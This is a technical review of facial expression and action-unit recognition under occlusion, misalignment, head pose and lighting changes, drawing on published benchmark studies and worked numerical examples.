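The classic laboratory study, *An analysis of facial expression recognition under partial facial image occlusion* (Kotsia, Buciu and Pitas, 2008), tested three recognition methods on posed faces: one based on Gabor textures, one that splits the image into parts, and one that tracks how far points on the face move. Zhang and colleagues' survey tabulates the results for JAFFE and for Cohn-Kanade (CK), a dataset of 97 people moving from a neutral face to a posed expression. In every combination of method and dataset that the survey lists, covering the mouth reduced accuracy more than covering the eyes. The losses were 3.7 to 7.2 points for the mouth and 2.5 to 5.0 for the eyes. Covering the left or right half made little difference, probably because the two halves of a posed face carry much the same information.

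The averages hide large differences between expressions. The table sets the Gabor method's losses on CK, in percentage points, beside the Py-Feat results.

| Expression | Kotsia: loss with eyes covered | Kotsia: loss with mouth covered | Py-Feat: masks that lowered recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.7 | 12.0 | Eyes, nose |
| Disgust | 12.6 | 9.0 | Mouth, nose |
| Fear | 0.5 | 5.8 | Eyes, nose |
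| Happiness | 2.4 | 7.4 | Mouth |
| Sadness | 4.5 | 5.6 | Eyes, nose |
| Surprise | 5.9 | 3.4 | Eyes |

The two experiments agree only on happiness, which depends mostly on the mouth, and surprise, which depends mostly on the eyes. For each of the other two emotions, anger and fear, one experiment found that the upper face matters most and the other found that the lower face does.

Some of this disagreement comes from the programs. In Zhang and colleagues' tables, one program lost 7.5 points on the JAFFE pictures with the eyes covered and 3.5 with the mouth covered, while another lost 3.2 and 20.8 on the same pictures. The second program improved on angry faces with the eyes covered, from 63.3% to 70.0%, but this is a gain of only two pictures because the set has about 30 angry faces. In a systematic review of expression recognition on covered faces, Vieira and Lopes also call the evidence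 inconclusive on whether covering the mouth or the eyes does more harm.

In *Facial Expressions Analysis Under Occlusions Based on Specificities of Facial Motion Propagation*, Poux, Allaert and colleagues (2019) measured motion in 25 regions of the face across 374 video sequences from CK+, an extended version of CK. They tested 21,294 combinations of neighbouring regions to see which ones identified each expression. The lower face mattered most for every expression except anger, for which the brows mattered most. Covering the mouth, cheeks and nose together caused the largest drop in recognition.

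Poux and colleagues also found that one region was almost enough to recognise happiness, surprise or disgust, while sadness needed three and anger six. This is partly because movement spreads through the skin. A smile also lifts the cheeks, so its movement remains visible around the edge of a small covering, though a still photograph would show only the raised cheeks. When Poux and colleagues chose the best six visible regions for each expression and covering, they recovered much of the lost accuracy.

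These faces are all posed, which may exaggerate the importance of the mouth. The clips in CK and CK+ end at the peak of a deliberate expression, when the mouth is often the part of the face that has changed most. A model can learn to rely on it and neglect the rest. *Confidence-Weighted Local Expression Predictions for Occlusion Handling in Expression Recognition* (2016) reports this problem in a whole-face model tested on CK+ and on BU4D, another laboratory collection. A version built from small local areas of the face used more varied cues and coped better with a covered mouth.

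Results on web photographs vary. *FaceTopoNet* (2022) describes a test with black patches on AffectNet and FER2013 in which covering the eyes and covering the mouth lowered accuracy by about the same amount. In *OQ-FERNet*, Gao, Tan and Zhang (2026) tested nine models on RAF-DB faces with the eyes, the mouth or a random part covered. Covering the mouth lowered accuracy the most in all nine, by 4.4 to 11.8 points, compared with 3.5 to 8.9 points for the eyes. The gap between mouth and eyes ranged from 3.2 points for ShuffleNetV2, a small general-purpose network, to 0.9 for their own OQ-FERNet, which reweights regions of the face.

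The mix of expressions could account for some of the difference between the datasets. Suppose a model loses 10 points on happy faces and 4 on all others when the mouth is covered, but 2 points on happy faces and 6 on all others when the eyes are covered. On a test set with seven equally common expressions, covering the eyes causes the larger average loss, 5.4 points against 4.9 for the mouth. If 40% of the faces are happy, covering the mouth causes the larger loss, 6.4 points against 4.4 for the eyes. RAF-DB also has a large share of happy faces, while AffectNet's validation set is evenly balanced, so their overall results would differ in this direction even if the faces were equally natural.

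### Medical masks

A medical mask hides the mouth, the lower cheeks and usually most of the nose. Castellano and colleagues simulated a mask by cropping FER2013 images to a strip around the eyes and training a network only on those strips. Its accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 73.2% for the same type of network trained and tested on whole faces.

| Expression | Whole face | Eye strip | Loss in points |
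|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 67% | 52% | 15 |
| Neutral | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Anger | 67% | 56% | 11 |
| Happiness | 92% | 82% | 10 |
| Surprise | 84% | 75% | 9 |
| Sadness | 59% | 51% | 8 |
| Fear | 54% | 48% | 6 |

Accuracy for fear fell the least but was still the lowest. Accuracy for happiness stayed at 82% with the mouth hidden, perhaps because a broad smile also narrows the eyes and raises the cheeks.

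This design removes evidence without adding a mask's edges or colour, and the network had trained on the reduced view. Castellano and colleagues cite an experiment by Greco and colleagues, who digitally added masks to faces in RAF-DB. Accuracy fell from 85.7% on bare faces to 46.5% on masked ones, a loss of 39 points, compared with about 10 for the eye strips. The images and networks differed, so the 29-point gap does not isolate the effect of the mask's misleading edges and colour. But it suggests that a model not trained on masked faces can lose much more accuracy than the hidden mouth alone would explain. A later section covers how well training on masked faces reduces this loss.

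Using broader emotion categories did not solve the problem. Castellano and colleagues also trained their network to classify masked faces as positive, neutral or negative from the upper part of the face. It correctly classified about 83% of positive and neutral faces but only 33% of negative ones. Of the 95 negative faces in the validation set, it labelled 51 as neutral. A clinic using such a system on masked patients would record many negative expressions as neutral.

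### People looking at the same covered faces

The two experts and 13 other people to whom Kotsia and colleagues showed their covered faces also lost more accuracy when they couldn't see the mouth. Castellano and colleagues asked 81 volunteers to label 301 eye strips, 43 per expression, with five votes on each. They kept the 277 strips on which at least three voters agreed. The majority label matched the dataset's label on 49% of them, while the researchers report 63% accuracy for the model.

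The model's lead is probably smaller than 14 points. Its accuracy for each expression in this comparison is the same as on the full test set of 3,333 pictures, so the model and the volunteers may not have been tested on the same images. The volunteers' sample also had equal numbers of each expression, and weighting the seven expressions equally gives the model an accuracy of about 61%, a lead of 12 points. The model had also trained on thousands of strips with the dataset's labels, while the volunteers had no training and saw strips cut from pictures only 48 pixels wide.

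They did worst on fear, scoring 17% against the model's 48%. Random guessing among the seven options would score 14%. On sadness they beat the model, 58% to 51%. The dataset's labels record what earlier viewers saw in the whole face, so the test can't show who read the person's feelings better.

Experiments with larger, clearer faces confirm that masks also make expressions harder for people to identify, though scores depend on the pictures and answer options. Participants in *Face masks affect emotion categorisation, age estimation, recognition, and gender classification* identified 61.8% of expressions on full faces and 45.0% on masked ones. In *How facial masks alter the interaction of gaze direction, head orientation*, masks lowered accuracy by almost 10 points to 75.5%. Accuracy fell by about 30 points for sadness and about 15 for anger, but rose slightly for neutral faces. The researchers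 suggest that viewers who see less of a neutral face have fewer chances to read too much into it. The eye-strip network, however, lost 13 points on neutral faces.

### Sunglasses, hands and black rectangles

There are far fewer controlled results for real objects than for black patches. Zhang and colleagues list a 2009 experiment by Xia and colleagues on faces from two laboratory collections, in which accuracy was 87.5% on uncovered faces, 84.8% with hair across the face, 68.8% with sunglasses and 59.3% with a hand over the face. The system predates modern networks, so these figures are better evidence that the type of object matters than of how much accuracy a current model would lose. Gao and colleagues said in October 2026 that they used artificial masks because RAF-DB and AffectNet still lacked separate labels for masks, glasses, hair and hands.

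A hand usually leaves the face after a few seconds, as Zhang and colleagues point out, while sunglasses often stay on for a whole video. A model that combines frames may be able to use a clear view from before or after the hand passes, but if the sunglasses stay on throughout, no frame shows the eyes.

Black patches can overstate the harm of real objects. A model described in *Occlusion-Robust Facial Expression Recognition Based on Multi-Angle Feature Extraction* (2025) scored 92.11% on RAF-DB and 89.42% on its naturally covered faces, a gap of 2.7 points, or about 3.5 against the uncovered faces alone. On FERPlus the scores were 90.15% and 86.94%. A black mask over 30% of the face lowered ORSANet's accuracy by more than the gap between its scores on all RAF-DB faces and on the naturally covered ones. Part of the reason may be that these natural subsets include clear glasses. The training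 photographs also contain some glasses, hands and hair, but few black rectangles, so a model may have learned to ignore the real objects.

Adding a black patch to an existing photograph can't show how wearing a mask might change a person's behaviour. Someone who knows that the mask hides their smile might smile less, or nod instead. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed people express an emotion in the same way with and without a mask.

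Labels made from covered faces can also be consistently wrong. *Masked emotions* cites an experiment by Carbon in which viewers mistook disgust for anger in almost 40% of cases when the face was masked, compared with 2% when it was bare. If annotators make the same mistake in a dataset of real masks, a model trained on it learns to label many disgusted faces as angry, and a test that uses the same labels scores those errors as correct.

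## What happens when the face is badly aligned or turned away?

Facial landmarks can be misplaced even when nothing covers the face, but networks trained on badly aligned faces still perform fairly well on such faces. Performance drops more when the type of misalignment was absent from the training data or changes from frame to frame. Nodding or turning the head is a separate problem because rotating the image cannot correct it.

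### Levelling a face from two eye points

The simplest alignment uses only the eyes. If a landmark program puts them at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the tilt of the face and the scaling it needs are

θ = arctan[(y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)]

s = D / √[(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)²]

where D is the distance between the eyes in the finished crop. The program then moves every point p of the picture to

p′ = M + s R(−θ) (p − m)

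The point m is the midpoint between the detected eyes, M is where that midpoint should be in the crop, and R(−θ) is a rotation that cancels the tilt.

If an upright face has eyes 60 pixels apart and one eye point is 6 pixels too high, the program calculates a tilt of arctan(6/60), about 5.7 degrees, and rotates a face that was already level. The rotation moves a mouth 66 pixels below the eyes about 6.6 pixels sideways relative to them. The midpoint between the eye points is also 3 pixels too high, so the whole face sits 3 pixels too low in the crop. If the eye point is instead 6 pixels too far out, the program measures 66 pixels between the eyes and shrinks the face by 9%.

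An error of 6 pixels is large but plausible. Cheong and colleagues tested three landmark programs for Py-Feat, and the best had an average error on web photographs of about 5% of the distance between the eyes, or 3 pixels on this face.

Niinuma, Onal Ertugrul and colleagues (2021) point out in *Systematic Evaluation of Design Choices for Deep Facial Action Coding Across Pose* that aligning faces by the eyes produces larger errors at landmarks farther from the eyes, especially when the head is turned. They instead used Procrustes analysis, which finds the rotation, scale and shift that bring 68 landmarks closest to a template of a frontal face. Because the fit uses all 68 landmarks, one misplaced landmark has little effect. A hand over the lower face is a harder case, because it can displace many landmarks in the same direction and shift the fit with them.

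### Tilts and turns

Roll rotates the face within the plane of the picture, so rotating the picture back restores the upright face, apart from a little blur.

Yaw, a sideways turn of the head, moves each point by an amount that depends on its depth. In a simple projection, a point at horizontal position x and depth z lands at x cos ψ + z sin ψ after a turn of ψ. At 30 degrees, a nose tip 25 pixels in front of the eyes shifts 12.5 pixels sideways relative to them, and part of the far cheek disappears from view. Rotating, scaling or shifting the flat image cannot reverse this. Aligning on the eyes can also add distortion. At 45 degrees, eyes that were 60 pixels apart appear only 42 pixels apart, so scaling them back to 60 enlarges the face by 41% and puts the mouth 93 pixels below the eyes instead of 66.

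The program cannot correct for pitch, or nodding, because the eyes stay level and equally far apart. But the vertical distances between brows, eyes and mouth change with pitch, just as they do when someone lowers their brows or drops their jaw. The abstract of *FACSCaps*, a network for detecting action units at any head angle, attributes the loss of accuracy to methods that treat the face as flat, "like a sheet of paper".

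Some programs instead fit a three-dimensional model of a face to the landmarks and redraw the face from the front. They have to fill in the parts the camera could not see, often by assuming that the two halves of a face are nearly the same, so a smirk on the visible side could appear on both.

### Can a network do without alignment?

An earlier study, *Choose Settings Carefully* (Bishay, Ghoneim and colleagues, 2021), tested whether levelling the face helps. Mina Bishay, of the emotion-software company Affectiva, and colleagues used about 55,000 videos of people in more than 90 countries watching advertisements, in which trained coders had marked the action units. The standard model, a small network that detects 12 action units, received grey 96-by-96-pixel faces with the eyes level. In each experiment, the team changed one setting, retrained the network and tested it on balanced samples,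 where guessing would score 50%.

| Setting | Average accuracy, 12 AUs (%) | AU1, inner brow up (%) | AU12, lip corners up (%) | Operations per image (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.3 | 75.5 | 84.8 | 82 |
| No alignment | 75.5 | 70.1 | 84.4 | 82 |
| 48 × 48 pixels | 74.7 | 69.6 | 83.8 | 21 |
| 256 × 256 pixels | 77.2 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 512 |
| Colour | 77.3 | 76.1 | 85.2 | 92 |
| Standard, 80% of training videos | 75.9 | 70.1 | 84.3 | 82 |

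Removing alignment lowered the network's score by 0.8 points on average, slightly less than colour had raised it. More than half of the total loss came from AU1, which fell by 5.4 points. AU6, the raising of the cheeks, fell by 1.6 points, and the other ten action units changed by less than a point. By comparison, increasing the resolution from 48 to 256 pixels added 2.5 points but took 24 times as much computation.

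Bishay and colleagues therefore recommend alignment for AU1 and AU6 and say that developers can otherwise skip it. However, AU1 also scored 70.1% with alignment and 80% of the training videos, and it scored 60% with alignment and 60% of the videos. Accuracy on this movement seems to vary with any change in training, so a single comparison can't show how much of the 5.4-point difference is due to alignment.

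The team also tested each network on the same kind of crop it was trained on. The network without alignment was trained on tilted heads and on faces that the team had artificially sheared and rescaled, so it could learn to allow for them. The experiment can therefore show whether a developer needs alignment, but not how much worse a model trained only on level faces would perform after a sudden alignment error.

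Niinuma and colleagues compared Procrustes alignment with plain resizing on images from FERA 2017, a public challenge whose organisers rendered three-dimensional recordings of faces at nine head angles (three pitches by three yaws). Procrustes alignment was better by only about 1%, perhaps because the network had enough capacity to learn all nine angles. They add that, in another study, some form of alignment often helped when the test angles were missing from the training data.

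### Errors that the model did not train on

A direct test would shift, rotate or rescale the face crops given to a trained affect model by known amounts and count how many predictions change. Such tests of expression or action-unit models are hard to find, but researchers who study facial landmark detection have run them on their own programs.

*An Empirical Study of Recent Face Alignment Methods* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2015) tested 11 landmark programs after moving the face box by 1% to 21% of its size in random directions and, separately, rescaling it to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its size. On an accuracy score with a maximum of 0.2, CFAN, the second-best program, fell from 0.145 to 0.130 when the box moved by 5%, and it ranked second from last at 10%. A box that was 10% too small lowered its score to 0.127. Several programs barely reacted to shifts below 5%, and most coped better with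 rescaling than with shifts.

All 11 programs lost accuracy when the researchers replaced the face detector that suited each one best with a different one. Two detectors can both find the face but draw boxes that include different amounts of forehead and chin. These programs are more than a decade old, and the scores measure landmarks rather than expressions, so the results are weak evidence of how much accuracy a current affect model would lose. Yang and colleagues' advice to use the same detector in training and in practice still seems sound, because changing the detector also changes the affect model's input.

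The closest equivalent for expressions is *Impact of facial landmark localization on facial expression recognition* (Belmonte, Allaert and colleagues, 2019). Two synchronised cameras recorded 15 people making seven expressions, including neutral. One camera was mounted on a helmet and kept a frontal view as the head moved. The other stood still while the person tilted, nodded, turned or moved sideways. The team trained classifiers on the helmet recordings. They then used landmarks from six programs to redraw each face in the stationary camera's recordings as seen from the front, and tested the classifiers on the results.

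With features from a deep network, accuracy fell from 86.8% on the helmet recordings to between 49.8% and 55.6%, depending on the landmark program. With a method that tracks skin motion, it fell from 84.2% to between 14.0% (no better than guessing) and 31.8%.

Landmark error explains only part of this. With landmarks checked and corrected by hand, the motion method still scored only 33.7%. The redrawn faces differ from real frontal faces, and Belmonte and colleagues warn that 5 to 10% of the redrawn ones can be of poor quality. Training the motion method on redrawn faces as well raised its score to 61.9% with the same corrected landmarks. More than half of the original loss therefore came from testing the classifier on a kind of picture that was missing from its training data.

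### Jitter from frame to frame

A face detector's box that shifts between frames can make a still face appear to move, whereas a box that sits 5 pixels too low in every frame distorts the face in a constant way. Yang and colleagues showed that a common detector's box jumped by several pixels between consecutive frames of a motionless face, and even of a photograph, possibly because of tiny changes in lighting.

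Detected landmarks also jitter from frame to frame, and alignment passes that jitter on to the whole face. With eyes 60 pixels apart, an eye point that jumps vertically by 1 pixel rotates the face by about one degree and moves the mouth 1.1 pixels sideways. If a real smile moves a lip corner 6 pixels in half a second, or 15 frames, it moves 0.4 pixels a frame, less than half the false movement. A network that compares neighbouring frames has to distinguish the smile from this larger jitter, though only the smile keeps moving in one direction.

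Xiang, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *The Blessing and the Curse of the Noise behind Facial Landmark Annotations*, measured jitter as

SDD = (1/d) √[Σⱼ (Δⱼ − Δ̄)² / (n − 1)]

where Δⱼ is a landmark's error in frame j, Δ̄ is its average error over n frames, and d is the distance between the outer corners of the eyes. A point that is wrong by the same amount in every frame has an SDD of zero. In their example, the ends of the eyebrows were the least stable points, followed by the lowest point of the lips. That is unfortunate for action-unit detection, because brow and jaw movements show up in exactly those places.

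Much of the trouble starts with the training data, because annotators mark the same mouth corner in different places. Xiang and colleagues trained landmark networks on data with added random errors of up to 3%. These networks were about as accurate on photographs as one trained without the added errors, but in a separate comparison a network trained on noisy landmarks jittered more. A developer who compared only average error on photographs would miss this difference. The steadiest network was trained on artificial videos, made by gradually changing the brightness, size and perspective of a still image.

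Belmonte and colleagues' results show that unstable landmarks can make recognition worse. They compared software landmarks with the hand-corrected ones, this time training and testing on redrawn faces. Even when the head stayed still, the motion method scored 11 points lower with software landmarks, on average across the six programs. The drop ranged from less than one point with the best program to 20 with the worst. The deep network, which used a single frame, scored about two points lower.

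Landmark accuracy predicted these losses poorly. TCDCN ranked fifth of six programs on landmark accuracy. Averaged over the six emotional expressions, the deep network lost only 1.8 points with TCDCN, its smallest loss with any program, while the motion method lost 19.2 points, its largest. The usual accuracy score gives landmarks along the jaw, which hardly matter for expressions, as much weight as those around the eyes and mouth. All six programs were also least accurate around the peak of an expression, which is normally the best moment to recognise it. A later section covers further problems with landmark errors in patients.

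### Action units from 0 to 45 degrees

On the same recordings, with hand-corrected landmarks and redrawn faces, the deep network classified 80.8% of clips correctly when the head stayed still, 81.9% when it rolled, 81.8% when it turned sideways and 60.9% when it nodded. Redrawing appears to cope with sideways turns, perhaps because one side of the face can stand in for the other, which isn't true of the top and bottom.

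Namba and colleagues (2021), in *Viewpoint Robustness of Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems*, tested action unit detection programs that psychologists use. Twelve Japanese volunteers imitated photographs of six emotional expressions while four cameras filmed them from the front and from 15, 30 and 45 degrees to the side, giving 288 images, 72 per angle. Every angle shows the same people making the same expressions, which is not the case in test sets of turned faces from the web. Two certified coders marked the action units, and the researchers used the frontal-view marks as the correct answer at every angle.

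| Program | Accuracy overall | Effect of turning the head |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFace | Best | Declined gradually; no significant change from 0° to 15° or from 30° to 45° |
| FaceReader 7 (commercial) | Second | Steady up to 30°, then much worse at 45° |
| Py-Feat | Third | No significant change |

Py-Feat's accuracy stayed flat partly because it started low. On frontal faces, it was worse than the other two programs at detecting dimpled cheeks (AU14), lowered lip corners (AU15) and tightened lips (AU23). OpenFace lost accuracy on those three and on raised chins (AU17) at 45 degrees. FaceReader lost accuracy on the action units that together make up the textbook expression of surprise (AU1, AU2, AU5, AU25 and AU26). All three programs detected raised lip corners (AU12) and parted lips (AU25) well at most angles, but none detected tightened eyelids (AU7) well.

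The comparison probably understates how much a 45-degree view hurts performance. FaceReader could process all 72 frontal images but only 60 of the 72 at 45 degrees, and the three programs were compared on the images that remained. The 12 missing images were probably among the hardest. Namba and colleagues also dropped a fourth program, the AFAR toolbox, from the main analysis because it gave usable results for only 16 of the 72 images at 45 degrees.

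Cheong and colleagues later ran a newer Py-Feat detector on the same photographs. Its accuracy tended to fall as the angle grew, with large drops at 45 degrees for AU9, AU12, AU17 and AU26. The drop for AU12 seems to contradict the earlier result, but the two teams used different versions of the detector and different measures. Namba and colleagues reported the area under a curve, which depends only on whether faces with the movement get higher scores than faces without it. Cheong and colleagues used F1, which also depends on the detector's threshold. If turning the head lowers every score by the same amount, the area under the curve stays the same but F1 can fall.

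### Repairing the crops in Aff-Wild2

The frames of Aff-Wild2 combine most of these faults, and face size also varies from frame to frame. The dataset includes face crops, but many are so small that enlarging them can blur the details of an expression. For the expression track of the tenth Affective Behavior Analysis in-the-Wild (ABAW) workshop in 2026, Sun and Gao ran a newer face detector on the raw video and cut out the three squares described earlier. They compared the crops by training a simple classifier on the features from each. The scores below are macro F1 on the official validation videos.

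| Backbone | Official crops | New crops, 1.2 × box | New crops, 1.5 × box | Average of three new crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on general images only | 0.301 | 0.331 | 0.319 | 0.336 |
| Also trained on expressions | 0.358 | 0.425 | 0.422 | 0.426 |
| Same, with black borders in training | 0.353 | 0.421 | 0.425 | 0.434 |

Most of the improvement came from recropping the faces. With the expression-trained backbone, one new crop added 0.067 to the score, and averaging three crop sizes added almost nothing more. Black borders in the training images added another 0.009, which is small compared with the spread across the team's five data splits. The borders raised the score slightly on the largest crops and lowered it slightly on the smaller ones.

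The new crops are both more detailed and better placed, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Smoothing, which replaced each frame's scores with the median over 101 frames, raised the score of the full system, which also used sound, by 0.024. Sun and Gao won the track by only 0.005 on the test videos, so the crops alone can't explain the win.

Current open toolkits still align the face first. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) uses landmarks to bring every face to a fixed scale, orientation and position. Wu and colleagues write that later models then receive "spatially invariant inputs" when the head moves. That holds when the head shifts, moves closer or farther away, or tilts sideways, but a nod or a turn still changes the image. OpenFace 3.0 has a new face detector and landmark program, so the 2021 results for OpenFace at different angles may not apply to it.

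During training, Wu and colleagues randomly crop and flip the faces, applying the same change to every frame of a clip so that the movement stays coherent. A network trained this way can learn to ignore a crop that is off by the same amount throughout a clip, but its training includes crops that jump between frames only if the original videos contain that jitter.

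## What does changing light do to the predictions?

Moderately brightening or darkening a whole image has little effect on most recent affect models. Extreme changes do far more harm. Light from one side or from below can also alter the score for an action unit, even when the image is bright enough. Most published tests change only the overall brightness, which software can do with a single multiplication.

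Real light varies in more ways than that. A lamp to one side lights one cheek and leaves the other in shadow. With a bright window behind the person, the camera sets its exposure for the window and the face comes out dark. A coloured lamp changes the balance of red, green and blue. In a dim room, the camera exposes each frame for longer and amplifies the signal, so the video may look bright enough but be noisy and smeared.

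### From lamp to pixel

A simple model of reflection gives the brightness of a patch of skin as

I = ρ L max(0, cos θ)

where ρ is the reflectance of the skin (the share of light it sends back), L is the strength of the lamp, and θ is the angle between the direction the skin faces and the direction of the lamp. The model leaves out shine, light from the walls, the shadow that the nose casts and the camera's own processing.

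The fold that runs from the nose to the corner of the mouth can be treated as two strips of skin, one tilted 15 degrees to the left and the other 15 degrees to the right. If skin that faces the lamp directly has a pixel value of 200, then with the lamp in front, both strips have a value of 193 (200 × cos 15°) and the fold is invisible. With the lamp 60 degrees to one side, the strips face it at 45 and 75 degrees, and their values are 141 and 52. The side lighting gives a relaxed face a strong edge beside the mouth, where smiling or wrinkling the nose would also deepen the fold.

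Side light can also hide a crease. One wall of a horizontal forehead line tilts up and the other tilts down, so a lamp at the side strikes both at the same angle and both have a value of 97.

Dimming the lamp multiplies the brightness of both strips by the same number, so software can undo most of the change by rescaling the picture. Scaling the brightness of a whole image is therefore a mild test of robustness. Moving the lamp changed the ratio between the strips' brightness from 1 to 2.7, which no single multiplication can reverse.

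A colour cast multiplies the red, green and blue values by different factors, but edges within each colour channel remain. Colour also seems to matter little for action units, since the network Bishay and colleagues trained on greyscale images scored only one point lower than their colour version. Direct tests of affect models under coloured lamps, or with a window behind the face, are hard to find.

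### Brighter and darker copies

An ordinary image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Multiplying the values by 1.9 to brighten the image pushes any above 134 past the maximum, and the software stores them all as 255, so two patches of cheek at 150 and 180 become the same white. Multiplying by 0.1 to darken it leaves only about 26 levels, so patches at 154 and 151 both become 15. Rescaling the values afterward can't restore either difference.

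Cheong and colleagues tested Py-Feat's detectors on darkened and brightened images, multiplying each image by a random factor between 0.1 and 0.8 to darken it and between 1.2 and 1.9 to brighten it. Most of the deep networks were fairly stable. The detectors that use histograms of oriented gradients, a hand-designed count of edge directions, lost much more performance in both versions. Both of Py-Feat's action-unit detectors are of this kind, while its default expression classifier is a deep network.

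Software for these histograms usually rescales edge strengths within small blocks, which should cancel the effect of multiplying every pixel by the same factor. The harm therefore probably comes from saturation and rounding. Only about one in seven of the darkened images had a factor below 0.2, so the average for the dark set is a poor guide to performance in a nearly unlit room.

Yang, Wang and colleagues tested more extreme brightness changes in *Benchmarking Commercial Emotion-Detection Systems using Realistic Distortions of Facial Image Datasets*. They sent 838 posed laboratory photographs to five commercial services at several brightness levels. On their scale, −100% makes a picture black and +100% makes it white. Each cell gives the accuracy over all pictures, then the share of pictures in which the service found a face, both in percent.

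| Service | −75% | −50% | Original | +50% | +75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 30.6 / 94.9 | 67.5 / 100 | 86.8 / 100 | 78.0 / 100 | 45.2 / 95.0 |
| Baidu | 36.5 / 69.2 | 87.2 / 99.8 | 95.8 / 100 | 82.6 / 90.7 | 3.8 / 5.6 |
| Face++ | 24.2 / 77.0 | 65.8 / 100 | 81.5 / 100 | 71.8 / 99.6 | 22.4 / 53.0 |
| Microsoft | 9.7 / 14.8 | 80.9 / 99.5 | 84.7 / 100 | 71.1 / 92.4 | 0.5 / 0.8 |
| Affectiva | 12.8 / 29.5 | 64.0 / 96.4 | 67.0 / 97.4 | 58.1 / 90.8 | 7.0 / 12.2 |

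Lighting changes of 25% in either direction, which the table omits, lowered every service's score by less than five points. At −75%, Amazon's service still found a face in nearly every picture but labelled only a third of those faces correctly. Microsoft's found few faces but labelled about two thirds of them correctly. An application that can ask the user to switch on a lamp is better off with a missed face than with a wrong label. The vendors have probably changed their models since, so the difference between missing faces and mislabelling them matters more than the ranking.

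Boitel, Mohasseb and Haig (2025) altered the lighting and image quality of the BAUM-1 dataset of emotion videos and added sunglasses and blurred rectangles (*Enhancing facial emotion recognition using deep learning techniques in challenging conditions*). Their network showed "notable resilience" to some of the lighting changes, but covering the face significantly harmed its predictions. They trained the network on a range of these conditions as well as testing it on them, so a model trained only on clean video might do worse.

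### Light from the side and from below

In *Effect of Illumination on Automatic Expression Recognition*, Stratou, Ghosh and colleagues scanned 23 people inside a sphere of 156 LED lights. They recorded the shape of each face separately from its reflectance, so they could render the same expression under different lighting. They did this for six expressions from 15 of the people under nine kinds of light, and ran the action-unit program CERT on the 810 images. Each expression is identical under all nine lights, so any change in a face's score comes from the light.

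On neutral faces, the score for AU4 (lowered brows) changed most when the lamp was below the face or at its lower left. AU1 (raised inner brows) changed most with light from the side, and AU9 (wrinkled nose) with light from above or below. Larger shadows around the brow ridge and the nose probably matter more than small creases. Creases show up most when light falls across them, so side light should affect AU4 most, since scowl lines are mostly vertical, and light from above or below should affect AU1 most, since the forehead lines of raised brows are horizontal.

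Stratou and colleagues also checked whether AU1 scores still separated raised brows from a neutral face. The difference was clear under even light (p < 0.01) and clearer with a lamp above the head. It was no longer statistically significant with a lamp on the left (p ≈ 0.09) or below (p ≈ 0.13), though with 15 faces, that doesn't prove the difference had disappeared. It remained significant with a lamp on the right. Since the two sides of a face are much alike, chance may explain part of the pattern.

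Stratou and colleagues could partly reverse the effect of lighting. Dividing one image of a face by another, taken in the same pose under different light, cancels the reflectance and leaves only the change in light. They computed this ratio on a similar scanned face and applied it to the target picture. After the correction, AU1 scores under one side lamp no longer differed significantly from those under even light. The method requires knowing where the lamp was, which a phone app would first have to estimate.

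CERT is an old program that relies on edge and texture features, and a current network may be less sensitive to lighting. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with one, although suitable recordings exist. *Learning Physics-guided Face Relighting under Directional Light* (2019) describes a studio where 21 people held expressions for about half a second while 32 lamps flashed in turn, one per video frame. The dataset excludes takes in which the person moved. It was made to train software that changes the lighting in a portrait, but an affect model could run on the same frames.

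The closest large test of a modern network concerns identity rather than affect, so it is only an analogy. *Towards End-to-End Neural Face Authentication in the Wild* (Varkarakis, Yao and Corcoran, 2021) tested whether the ArcFace network could tell if two celebrity photographs showed the same person after software had relit one of them. The table gives the share of same-person pairs that ArcFace accepted at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

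| Light on one picture of the pair | True matches accepted |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 |
| From above | 0.925 |
| From the right | 0.86 |
| From the left | 0.85 |
| From below | 0.725 |

People are used to light from above, and the ordinary photographs used to train networks presumably show mostly the same lighting. The study left out 1,778 of the 30,000 pictures because the face detector failed on at least one version of each, so the measured drop in performance is smaller than it would be in use. ArcFace's performance did not drop measurably on two sets of real photographs with three and four kinds of laboratory lighting. Varkarakis and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of lights in those sets, but the relighting software could also have caused part of the drop on relit pictures. Side light could well harm expression models more than identity models, because expression models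 need the small changes of shape around the mouth and brows that identity models learn to ignore.

### Dim rooms, real and simulated

A photograph taken in dim light is noisier than a bright photograph darkened afterwards. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N, which is 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. Multiplying the brighter picture by 0.01 makes it as dark as the dimmer one but keeps the 1% variation. A real camera would also amplify the dim picture, noise included, until it looked normal. A longer exposure reduces the noise but blurs movement. A head moving at 150 pixels a second smears over 5 pixels in a 1/30-second exposure, compared with 0.6 pixels in a 1/250-second exposure.

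Noise and blur affect models differently from darkness. In the tests by Yang, Wang and colleagues, Microsoft's service was the worst on the darkest pictures but the best under the strongest noise, where it scored 74.2% and Baidu's fell to 54.7%. Under the strongest blur, Microsoft's scored 41.8% and Amazon's 83.2%. Dim video combines all three problems, and no service handled all three well. The 19 identity networks that Kang and colleagues tested also differed by condition, averaging 98.7% under brightness changes and 83.6% under random pixel noise.

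Recordings in real low light are scarce. The main collection is Oulu-CASIA, which *Cross-Centroid Ripple Pattern for Facial Expression Recognition* (2022) describes. In it, 80 people pose six expressions in good light, by the light of a computer screen, and in near-darkness. An ordinary camera and a near-infrared camera record each condition, giving 2,880 sequences. *Advanced local motion patterns for macro and micro facial expression recognition* (2018) notes that most studies use only the sequences in normal light, so a high score on Oulu-CASIA is usually not evidence of robustness to darkness.

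More recent work also finds that low light makes recognition harder. Xie, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *A joint learning method for low-light facial expression recognition*, report that the performance of methods developed for normal light "drops sharply" on low-light images. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InCarEmo*, recorded 3,600 clips of scripted conversations in parked cars, with ordinary and infrared video, and still list low light among the unsolved difficulties. Real night driving would be harder than these recordings, because the 25 participants performed emotions on request and the team re-recorded clips in which something covered the face.

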